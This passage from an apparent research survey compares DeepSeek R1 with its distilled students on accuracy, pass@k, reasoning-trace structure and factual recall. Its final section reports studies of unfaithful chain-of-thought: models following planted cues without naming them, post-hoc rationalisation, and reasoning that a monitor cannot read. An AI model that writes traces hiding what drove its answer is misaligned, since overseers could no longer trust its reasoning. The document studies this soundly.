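A researcher who wants to study reinforcement learning could avoid the distilled models and train a small model the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek tried this early on with a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and made no good use of the extra text. DeepSeek saw clear gains only with a 32B dense model and with mixture-of-experts models of 230B and 671B parameters. It advises anyone testing reinforcement learning from scratch to use a sufficiently large model.

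DeepSeek's own paper contains a counterexample, though. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 for Alibaba's chat version, and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, against 4.6. Alibaba had released the base model in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, so DeepSeek could be confident that it had not been trained on long reasoning traces from the web. The gain therefore came from reinforcement learning and not from imitation of another reasoner. It is unclear why one 7B model failed and another succeeded. The successful one was specialised in mathematics, so it may have produced enough correct answers to reinforce.

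Higher accuracy in a small model may also come from something other than better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three chat models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as DeepSeek. The game is small enough to list every position and compute the best moves. The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models, made to use the same answer format, did so in 0.4 to 8 per cent.

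Nagar and Tan then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations. Before any reinforcement learning, the probes already identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, with no errors. They identified the strategic situation (whether a player must block, for example) only partly, and training did not improve this. With training, the stage of the game came to dominate the activations in the middle layers. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the matching move only a little over half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on cues in the prompt and acquired no higher-level strategic concepts.

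The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. On boards with at least five legal moves, the best model found a best move 63.6 per cent of the time, against 39.2 per cent for random legal play, so it had learned something about which moves are good. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would not detect a strategy that the model works out in its trace, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. The experiment also does not compare reinforcement learning with imitation, because the fine-tuned models only repeated the prompt.

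Still, these results make a small model trained with reinforcement learning a doubtful substitute for R1. It may learn different things from R1 despite sharing its training method, because reinforcement learning can only work with what a model already produces, and V3-Base gave it far more to work with. A 1.5B model trained this way could help show how a reward changes behaviour. For studying R1's long reasoning, DeepSeek's experience suggests starting at around 32B, the size of QwQ-32B and the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model.

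### Covering the teacher's answers or concentrating on a few

Accuracy is only part of the comparison, because the two methods can also leave a model with a different variety of answers. Suppose a teacher gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and a student with probability $q(y)$. Two measures of how far apart they are, both called Kullback–Leibler divergences, differ only in whose answers they average over:

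$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence is large when the teacher often gives an answer that the student almost never gives. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises this divergence, up to a constant. This training is called mode-covering because it pushes the student to give some probability to every answer the teacher might give. The reverse divergence is large when the student gives answers that the teacher would rarely give. Training on it is called mode-seeking because the student can do well by settling on one of the teacher's most common answers.

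Take a teacher that solves a type of problem by method A or method B equally often, and rarely mixes them up into a wrong answer. The student is too small to copy this exactly and can become only one of two things:

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| Method B | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| Muddle of the two | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward divergence from teacher | – | 0.31 | 1.59 |
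| Reverse divergence from teacher | – | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Mode-covering training prefers the broad student and puts up with its muddles. Mode-seeking training prefers the narrow one, which has nearly lost method B.

Suppose both students take a test in which either method works on nine problems out of ten, and only method B works on the tenth. With one attempt per problem, the broad student scores 66.5 per cent on average and the narrow one 89.2. With eight attempts, where one success is enough, the broad student scores 99.7 per cent and the narrow one 90.8. A model that scores higher than another with one attempt per problem can therefore score lower with several.

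The comparison is looser for reinforcement learning, which has no teacher to match. Maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drift from a reference model is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence from a target distribution. In that target, each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescaled. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, the target is practically the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A model that matched the target exactly would use methods A and B in the same proportions as the reference model. However, training uses small samples, and a correct method that never appears among the 16 attempts is not reinforced. Javaheri and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as mode-seeking only in some cases.

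This matters for any study that samples a student many times and reports how often a behaviour occurs. If the student's answers vary more than R1's, a behaviour found in 5 per cent of the student's answers could be almost absent from R1's.

Fine-tuning does not guarantee variety, though, since a student can cover only what is in its samples. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared training a chat model on 16 solutions per question from QwQ-32B with training it on its own data, designed to show several ways of solving each problem. The QwQ data scored 10.95 on the Vendi Score, which measures how many distinct items a collection effectively contains, against 13.81 for the self-generated data. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on QwQ's solutions also solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than the model trained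 on its own data. DeepSeek's samples may be limited in the same way, since most of them also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy over many attempts

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to ask whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

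One study compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell.

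To check whether base models reach the right number by luck when given enough tries, the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also raised the trained model's sampling temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap between the two models.

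In the same study, Yue and colleagues compared the student R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with Oat-Zero, which was trained from that base with reinforcement learning. The student's pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's at every $k$, whereas the base overtook Oat-Zero as $k$ grew. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, brings in new reasoning patterns.

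The comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek's, since the student learned from a 671B model and Oat-Zero did not. But Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did, even when the teacher was a 14B model and both methods used the same questions. Two other results are consistent with this. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), distillation substantially raised the pass@k of a small Microsoft model. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a 1.5B and a 3B model but left pass@256 unchanged or slightly lower. However, that test could not have shown much of an increase, because the two base models already solved 97.2 and 92.7 per cent of the training problems within 256 attempts.

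Several papers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), early training favours answers that already work and may narrow what a model can solve, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rule-checked kind that DeepSeek used for reasoning problems.)

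*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects more directly that a falling average can hide real gains. The study tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed them in all 256 attempts, while others were no longer solved. Restricting updates to the group of problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's, but updates on easier problems could lower it.

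This is a strong reply to the general claim because it shows new problems becoming solvable and explains why the total can still fall. It doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary training often lowers pass@k. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves the selection of correct answers on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

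The dispute affects what experiments on students can show about R1. If Yue and colleagues are right about models of R1's size, V3-Base could already produce Dev2's solutions, and reinforcement learning only made them common enough to collect. The students' "new" patterns would then come largely from DeepSeek's pretraining, and experiments on them would show more about V3-Base than about reinforcement learning. If the replies are right, some of what the students copied was new. DeepSeek reports a pass@64 of 90.0 per cent for R1 on AIME 2024, and measuring V3-Base the same way would begin to settle the dispute.

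### Distillation on the student's own text

On-policy distillation, the second stage of Qwen3-8B's training, differs from reinforcement learning mainly in its feedback. The student generates the answers in both, but in distillation the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the reverse KL divergence at every token as the loss.

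Alibaba compared the two on an 8B model that had already gone through ordinary distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives pass@1 and pass@64 for both years of AIME:

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024, pass@1 / pass@64 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 / pass@64 (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0 / 90.0 | 42.8 / 83.3 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 / 90.0 | 55.5 / 83.3 | 17,920 |
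| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4 / 93.3 | 65.5 / 86.7 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a more accurate model than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines Lab reports replicating the result, also using a fraction of reinforcement learning's compute. The method has since spread to large models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten specialised teachers.

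Alibaba also takes the higher pass@64 as a sign that on-policy distillation expands what the student can solve. But each year's AIME has thirty problems, so the rises from 90.0 to 93.3 and from 83.3 to 86.7 are one extra problem each. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that a loss based on the reverse divergence reduces the variety of the student's outputs, as might be expected, and that the training signal becomes unstable where the teacher is unsure of the next token.

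### Reinforcement learning on a distilled student

Alibaba's reinforcement-learning run also suggests how much such training could add to DeepSeek's students. In that run, a distilled 8B model gained 12.6 points on AIME 2024 and 12.7 on AIME 2025, with no change in pass@64. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, reinforcement learning after distillation added about 7 points on average. The algorithm mattered there, since DAPO, a popular alternative, made the model steadily worse on AIME.

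DeepCoder-14B is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Yue and colleagues tested both models on LiveCodeBench and found that, as in mathematics, the model with further training did better with few attempts per problem but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew. Because that training started from a distilled student, it reduced the variety the student had gained from distillation.

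DeepCoder-14B's training history is closer to R1's than that of any of the six students, because both models were fine-tuned on the same samples and then trained with reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B's reinforcement learning covered only code and included none of R1's rewards for helpfulness or safety. However, its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning is public, unlike R1's, which makes it more practical for studying how reinforcement learning changes a model that has already learned R1's style of reasoning.

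## How the reasoning traces of parent and students compare

A student can score close to R1 without reasoning the way R1 does. The most direct way to check whether they reason alike is to compare their traces on the same problems, which first requires describing R1's traces.

### What R1's traces look like

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied traces from the full 671B model and found the same stages throughout. R1 first restates the problem and what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer, a stage they call the bloom cycle. Reconstruction cycles usually follow, in which R1 reconsiders part of that first attempt, often after a "Wait" or an "Alternatively". Finally, it writes that it is confident and gives its answer. To test this scheme, the researchers had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four kinds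 of task, then inspected its labels.

The opening and closing stages each stayed about the same length across tasks, and most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle is usually the longest. Later cycles tend to get shorter, though occasionally R1 tries a new approach in a long one. Many of the short cycles repeat a check that R1 has already made, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 had to find the total. It reached the correct answer, 3, in its bloom cycle, then questioned the meaning of "half that much" three more times. On a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table, it found the correct answer, 720, early on, later derived 240 and 480, and was still comparing approaches in its twentieth cycle. Repeated five-word sequences became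 more common as mathematics problems got harder.

To see how length relates to accuracy, Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell, and the same was true for the test as a whole. Since they compared traces of the same problem, the fall can't be due to hard problems having longer traces.

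The extra length may not cause the errors. R1 may start with a wrong approach and keep going because it never finds the answer. It may also find the right answer and then reject it. Marjanović and colleagues suggest both explanations and show an example of each, but stopping earlier would help only in the second case. On easy school problems, where R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, they could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy.

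They also caution that these patterns may owe much to DeepSeek's data selection and fine-tuning, which fits the record of annotators rewriting R1's early examples. A brief comparison with other models supports this caution: Qwen3's reasoning process resembled R1's, but that of OpenAI's gpt-oss was very different, although all three had an optimal range of length. Not every reasoning model, therefore, goes through these stages.

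### Turning a trace into a tree

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a way to measure and compare traces from different models. It represents each trace as a tree and records how the model moves around it. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch leads to a step that builds on the previous one.

Their clearest examples come from Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, R1 first tried routes that began with 11 + 11, one of which ended at 26. It then went back and found (3 − 11/11) × 12. In the tree, the four numbers are the root, each arithmetic operation leads one level down, and each finished attempt is a leaf. A move between nodes, called a jump, can be a new calculation, a verification of an earlier step, or a backtrack to try another route.

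Zeng and colleagues take six measures from this representation:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Solution count | Different solutions attempted, including unfinished ones |
| Jump distance | Branches between one attempted solution and the next, on average |
| Success rate | Share of attempted solutions that are correct |
| Verification rate | Share of moves that check earlier work |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one |
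| Forgetting rate | Share of traces that work out the same solution again |

In Game of 24, two attempts that differ only in their last operation are two branches apart, and two that differ from the first operation onward are six branches apart. A larger jump distance therefore means the model changes its approach more thoroughly.

Two further measures compare one model's trace with another's. Tree similarity uses the number of nodes that one would have to insert or delete to turn tree $T$ into tree $T'$ (the tree edit distance, or TED), divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree:

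$$\text{Sim}_T = 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(T, T')}{\max(|V|, |V'|)}$$

If one tree has 20 nodes and the other has 4, turning the smaller into the larger takes at least 16 insertions, so their similarity is at most 0.2. A model that makes a single attempt will therefore score low against one that makes many, even if its attempt exactly matches one of the other model's.

Jump similarity ignores the tree and looks only at the order of moves. For each trace, a table $P$ records how often each type of move follows each other type, for example how often a calculation leads to a check. The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such tables, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

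$$\text{Sim}_J = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P')$$

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro converts each trace from text to a tree, so its mistakes carry over into every measure. On 82 test traces with known trees, its output scored 0.943 for tree similarity and 0.940 for jump similarity. Gemini also wrote those traces, with human correction, so they may be easier for it to convert than real ones. People who inspected its trees for real MATH-500 traces judged 81 per cent correct for R1 and 80 per cent for QwQ-32B.

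### Students beside their base models and R1

Zeng and colleagues ran the 14B and 32B students, their Qwen2.5 base models and R1 on MATH-500 and Game of 24. The similarities between each student and the other two models were:

| Student | Test | Tree similarity to base | Tree similarity to R1 | Jump similarity to base | Jump similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
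| 14B | Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B | Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students are closer to R1 than to their base models in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the 32B student's tree similarity on MATH-500. On the same measure, the 14B student is closer to R1 by only 0.004, which is too small to mean much given the errors in conversion. On MATH-500, then, the students check and backtrack more like R1 than like their base models, but there is no good evidence that they divide up problems more like R1.

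The base models were already fairly close to R1 before distillation. On MATH-500, distillation raised the 14B model's tree similarity to R1 from 0.715 to 0.728 and its jump similarity from 0.771 to 0.878. It is hard to judge how close 0.878 is without knowing how similar two R1 traces for the same problem would be.

On the other measures, the students explored, verified, overthought and forgot more than their base models did, as R1 does too. But their success rates were often lower. They still solved more Game of 24 puzzles, because they made more attempts and varied them more.

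A student can have a lower success rate than its base model and still be more accurate, because the success rate is measured per attempt and accuracy per puzzle. Suppose a base model makes one attempt at each of ten puzzles and solves four. Its success rate and accuracy are both 40 per cent. A student that makes four attempts at each puzzle, and solves eight of the ten on its last attempt, has a success rate of 20 per cent and an accuracy of 80 per cent. The lower rate results partly from trying more often, so it doesn't by itself show that distillation made each step of reasoning worse.

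Zeng and colleagues describe the students in a figure caption as more accurate than their base models on MATH-500, but warn in the accompanying text that the students may be less accurate. They ran this comparison at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at 0.6 for its own scores. This study is not enough to conclude that distillation lowers accuracy on MATH-500.

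R1 itself gains in a similar way. On Game of 24, its success rate per attempt was about the same as that of DeepSeek-V3 prompted to reason step by step, but it solved more puzzles because it tried more solutions. QwQ-32B showed the same pattern when compared with Qwen2.5-32B. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve, because they counted separate answers to a problem, while ReJump counts attempts within one trace.

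### The 32B student and QwQ-32B

The 32B student has the same size and base model as QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B explored, verified and overthought more than the student, but the student had a higher success rate on MATH-500. They warn that the comparison is "not strictly controlled" because the two models' training data and length of training may differ greatly, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

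R1 also explored and verified more than the student. The 32B student seems to have learned a weaker form of R1's habits, so counting checks or changes of approach in the student's traces would probably underestimate how common they are in R1's.

A separate experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests one way the training methods could differ. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on Game of 24 and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and measured the models' traces during training. Jump distance grew on Game of 24, where variety helps. It shrank on MATH-500, where most problems have only one or two routes to the answer, while the success rate rose. Reinforcement learning thus adjusted each model's style to its task, whereas DeepSeek's students had no reward to adjust theirs. However, the experiment used a different model for each task and had no imitation-trained model for comparison.

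### Factual knowledge suffers more than reasoning

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested four students and three of Unsloth's quantised copies of R1, which keep all of R1's parameters but store them with fewer bits. AIME 2024, FOLIO (logical deduction) and Temporal Sequences (working out from a timeline when someone was free) mainly require reasoning. The fourth test, MuSiQue, has questions that combine several facts, and the models had to answer from memory.

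| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | FOLIO (%) | Temporal Sequences (%) | Average of the three (%) | MuSiQue, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| R1, 2.51-bit | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 17.0 |
| R1, 1.73-bit | 66.7 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 81.5 | 15.0 |
| R1, 1.58-bit | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 78.7 | 14.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
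| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 82.2 | 2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.7 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 0.0 |

The 32B student is within a point of R1 on the reasoning average, but it answers only about 3 of the 100 MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 17 for R1 and 14 for the 1.58-bit copy of R1. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. They ran R1 and its quantised copies only once, so the 2.51-bit copy's lead of one problem on AIME could be chance, but the gap on MuSiQue is too large to dismiss as chance.

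They describe distillation as compressing R1's knowledge, which is misleading for these models because most of a student's knowledge comes from Qwen's or Llama's pretraining. The 32B student's low score may therefore reflect Qwen2.5's training data as well as the student's size. Testing the base models on MuSiQue would help separate the two effects. The 7B and 8B students come from different families and both score zero, which suggests that size is the cause, although two weak models could both score zero on a test this hard even if one were better than the other.

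When Zhang, Kwek and colleagues supplied relevant passages with each question, the 7B student's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose from 3.6 to 13.5, above the 32B student's 11.0 without passages. Much of the 7B student's trouble was evidently missing facts, but not all of it, since its exact-match score still reached only 2 per cent.

For a study of R1 that involves factual recall, a quantised copy is a much better stand-in than the 32B student. R1's weights take up about 210 GB at 2.51 bits per parameter, so they need at least three 80 GB cards instead of nine.

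In the same tests, long answers were often wrong for parent and students alike. On AIME, R1 was right on 88.9 per cent of the problems where its output was shortest (the bottom 30 per cent by length) and 33.3 per cent of those where it was longest. The figures were 88.9 and 11.1 per cent for the 70B student, and 100 and 11.1 per cent for the 32B student. Each group contains only nine problems. Unlike Marjanović and colleagues' comparison, this one is between different problems, so it may show little more than that all three models write longer answers to harder questions.

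### Loops and invalid answers

Some traces never reach an answer. When Zhang, Kwek and colleagues pruned the 32B student by setting 70 per cent of its weights to zero, it repeated a few sentences about whether Beethoven was a conductor until it ran out of space. At 80 per cent it repeated a single sentence. The unpruned student scored 82.3 per cent on the same test, so pruning caused these loops, not distillation. Marjanović and colleagues saw similar failures in R1, which kept returning to the same obstacle in some coding tasks, apparently without end, and produced incoherent text when given very long documents.

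Loops complicate any experiment that scores final answers, because a missing answer usually counts as wrong or invalid. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues asked ordinary language models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, then compared the choices with those of human raters. They counted any reply other than one of the two words as invalid, and Apple's small OpenELM models gave no valid replies. But when the researchers compared the models' internal activations for the three words, the OpenELM models agreed with the human majority on 77 to 82 per cent of questions, close to the average person's 82 per cent. A small student that fails to produce an answer may likewise have the relevant knowledge.

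The written answers also depended heavily on model size. Their agreement rose from 44 per cent for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 chat model to 79 per cent for the 7B one, while agreement in the models' activations stayed between 78 and 80 per cent. A difference between a 1.5B student and R1 on such a task could therefore come from size alone.

### When the base model explains the difference

The same experiment gives another example of how a difference in base models can look like an effect of reasoning training. Measured by activations, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with people rose from 66 per cent before chat tuning to 79 per cent after it, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 81 to 82 per cent.

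If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also scored 66 per cent, comparing it with Alibaba's 7B chat model would suggest a 13-point loss from distillation. Comparing the 8B student with Llama's chat model might show almost no gap, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that distillation harms Qwen but not Llama.

The 7B student was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Alibaba's extra training in mathematics may have changed how that model represents everyday words. Comparing the student with the general Qwen2.5-7B could therefore mix the effect of specialising in mathematics with that of imitating R1. Separating the two requires testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. The 1.5B student needs the same control.

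### What resemblance in text can show

Similar traces are evidence that a student has learned R1's way of writing, but a model can produce them with very little learning. Zeng and colleagues put one to three of R1's traces into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without training either model. With more examples, the models' jump similarity to R1 rose steadily, meaning that their pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking became more like R1's. Their accuracy and tree similarity didn't consistently improve. On MATH-500, the students' moves also became more like R1's, but the structure of their solutions hardly did. A high jump similarity therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to reason like R1 or is following its style.

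The similarity measures also leave out much of what a trace contains. Two trees can have the same shape even if every step differs, and traces can have similar patterns of moves even if checking occurs only at the end of one and throughout the other. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Marjanović and colleagues obtained R1's traces from a hosting company, so describing the traces doesn't require a stand-in. Testing whether a check that the model writes in its trace affects the answer requires experiments that alter the trace or the model's activations.

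## How far answers depend on the written reasoning, and whether it is faithful

Researchers study two easily confused properties of reasoning traces. Reliance is whether the model would have answered differently without the trace, and faithfulness is whether the trace states the factors that produced the answer.

An answer can depend on written reasoning that is unfaithful, and reasoning can be faithful without affecting the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. A model might write several paragraphs that gradually lead it to C and never mention the professor. Its answer then depends on unfaithful reasoning. Another model might settle on C as soon as it reads the prompt, then write that it is following the professor. That reasoning is faithful, but the model would have answered C without it.

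### Three tests

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests that recur throughout this research. The simplest is to make a model answer immediately, then let it reason, and count how often its answer changes.

A finer test follows the model's confidence through the trace. After each step, the researchers interrupt and ask for an answer based on the reasoning so far. They record

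$$c_i = \Pr(A_f \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps written up to that point, and $A_f$ is the answer that the model gives in the end. If $c$ runs 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.95, the model's confidence grew as it wrote. If it runs 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96, the answer was practically fixed beforehand, and the trace may be a post-hoc rationalisation, which is reasoning written to justify an answer already reached.

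Both of these tests measure reliance. To test faithfulness, researchers plant a cue in the prompt that points to one of the options, keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, and count how many traces give the cue as a reason. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used as cues a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option and a block of metadata containing a supposed answer key. A trace that mentions the cue but doesn't give it as a reason for the answer counts as unfaithful.

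### Students change their answers most often

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three students (7B, 8B and 32B), three chat models, and two models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them chosen because earlier work found that written reasoning helps little on them. On average, the students changed their first answer in 65 per cent of cases, the chat models in 25 per cent, and the two models trained with reinforcement learning in 24 per cent.

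Three of the eight models are built on Qwen2.5-32B, so they make the fairest comparison. The table gives their accuracy before and after the trace:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (%) | QwQ-32B (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
| LSAT, reading | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 86 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
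| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

The student and QwQ-32B look much alike on GPQA and the three parts of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They differ sharply on CommonsenseQA, where the student's immediate answers are no better than guesses among five options. One of these questions asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). The student probably has such knowledge, since it gets 86 per cent of the LSAT reading questions right without a trace. It probably failed to use what it had learned when it had to answer immediately, perhaps because most of its fine-tuning samples put a long trace before the answer.

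This matters for the 65 per cent figure because a random guess among five options differs from the final answer about 80 per cent of the time, so a model that can only guess at first will seem to rely heavily on its trace. The 7B and 8B students start near chance on most of the nine tests. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report that the students were usually much less certain before reasoning. On a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely, the students averaged 0.59 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.13 for the reinforcement-learned models.

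The 24 per cent figure also depends on which tests are used. On analytical LSAT questions, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose by 53 points, so the model must have changed at least 53 per cent of its answers.

The confidence test showed a similar contrast. The students' confidence rose during the trace, often jumping sharply near the end, while Qwen3-32B's mostly stayed flat except on GPQA. QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the late jump as a sign that the students needed the whole trace. But the last step of a trace often states the conclusion, and a student that only copied its answer from that step would show the same jump.

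Lewis-Lim and colleagues hypothesize two reasons why the students rely more on their written reasoning. Fine-tuning on R1's worked solutions may have taught the students to apply procedures to many kinds of question. The students also had no further training on human preferences, so they weren't trained to write reasoning that people like instead of reasoning that they use. If the second reason is right, R1 should behave more like QwQ-32B than like its own students, since its last stage of training included a preference model. The researchers did not test R1, and they caution that their results cover only multiple-choice tasks and two cues.

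### R1 on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared four students with R1-0528, an update of the parent that DeepSeek released after the students. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the trace. They also forced early answers, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor to check whether the trace so far had indicated an answer.

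On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the probes could predict R1's final answer near the start of the trace, long before the monitor could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probes, the forced answers and the monitor all started around chance and improved together. The difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. R1 therefore relied on its trace much more for hard questions than for easy ones.

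The students behaved differently on the easy questions. Probe accuracy for the 7B, 14B and 32B students stayed flat for much of the trace and rose only late. For the 1.5B student, it started near chance and rose sharply in the second half. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' result is therefore not only a side effect of forcing early answers. Forcing does seem to underestimate small models, though, since forced answers did better relative to probes as model size increased.

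Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to R1's greater stored knowledge. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 7B, 14B and 32B students had similar curves and two other 32B models answered CommonsenseQA well without any trace. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training either, because the parent and students also have different base models. It covers only easy questions, because GPQA Diamond was too hard for the smaller students.

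Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, also found that reasoning traces help the students more than the parent. They suppressed the reasoning by replacing it with one sentence saying the model had finished thinking. On MATH-500, traces added about 10 points to the accuracy of three students (1.5B, 7B and 8B) and about 5 to R1's. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, R1 gained only marginally overall. The MATH-500 gains probably understate the value of written reasoning, because the prompts still asked for step-by-step work, which a model can do in the answer itself.

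R1's output has three parts: the trace, a written solution after it, and the final answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced one part at a time with random reasoning and kept the others fixed:

| Test | R1, unaltered (%) | Random trace (%) | Random written solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 |
| Multiplication | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 |
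| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7 |

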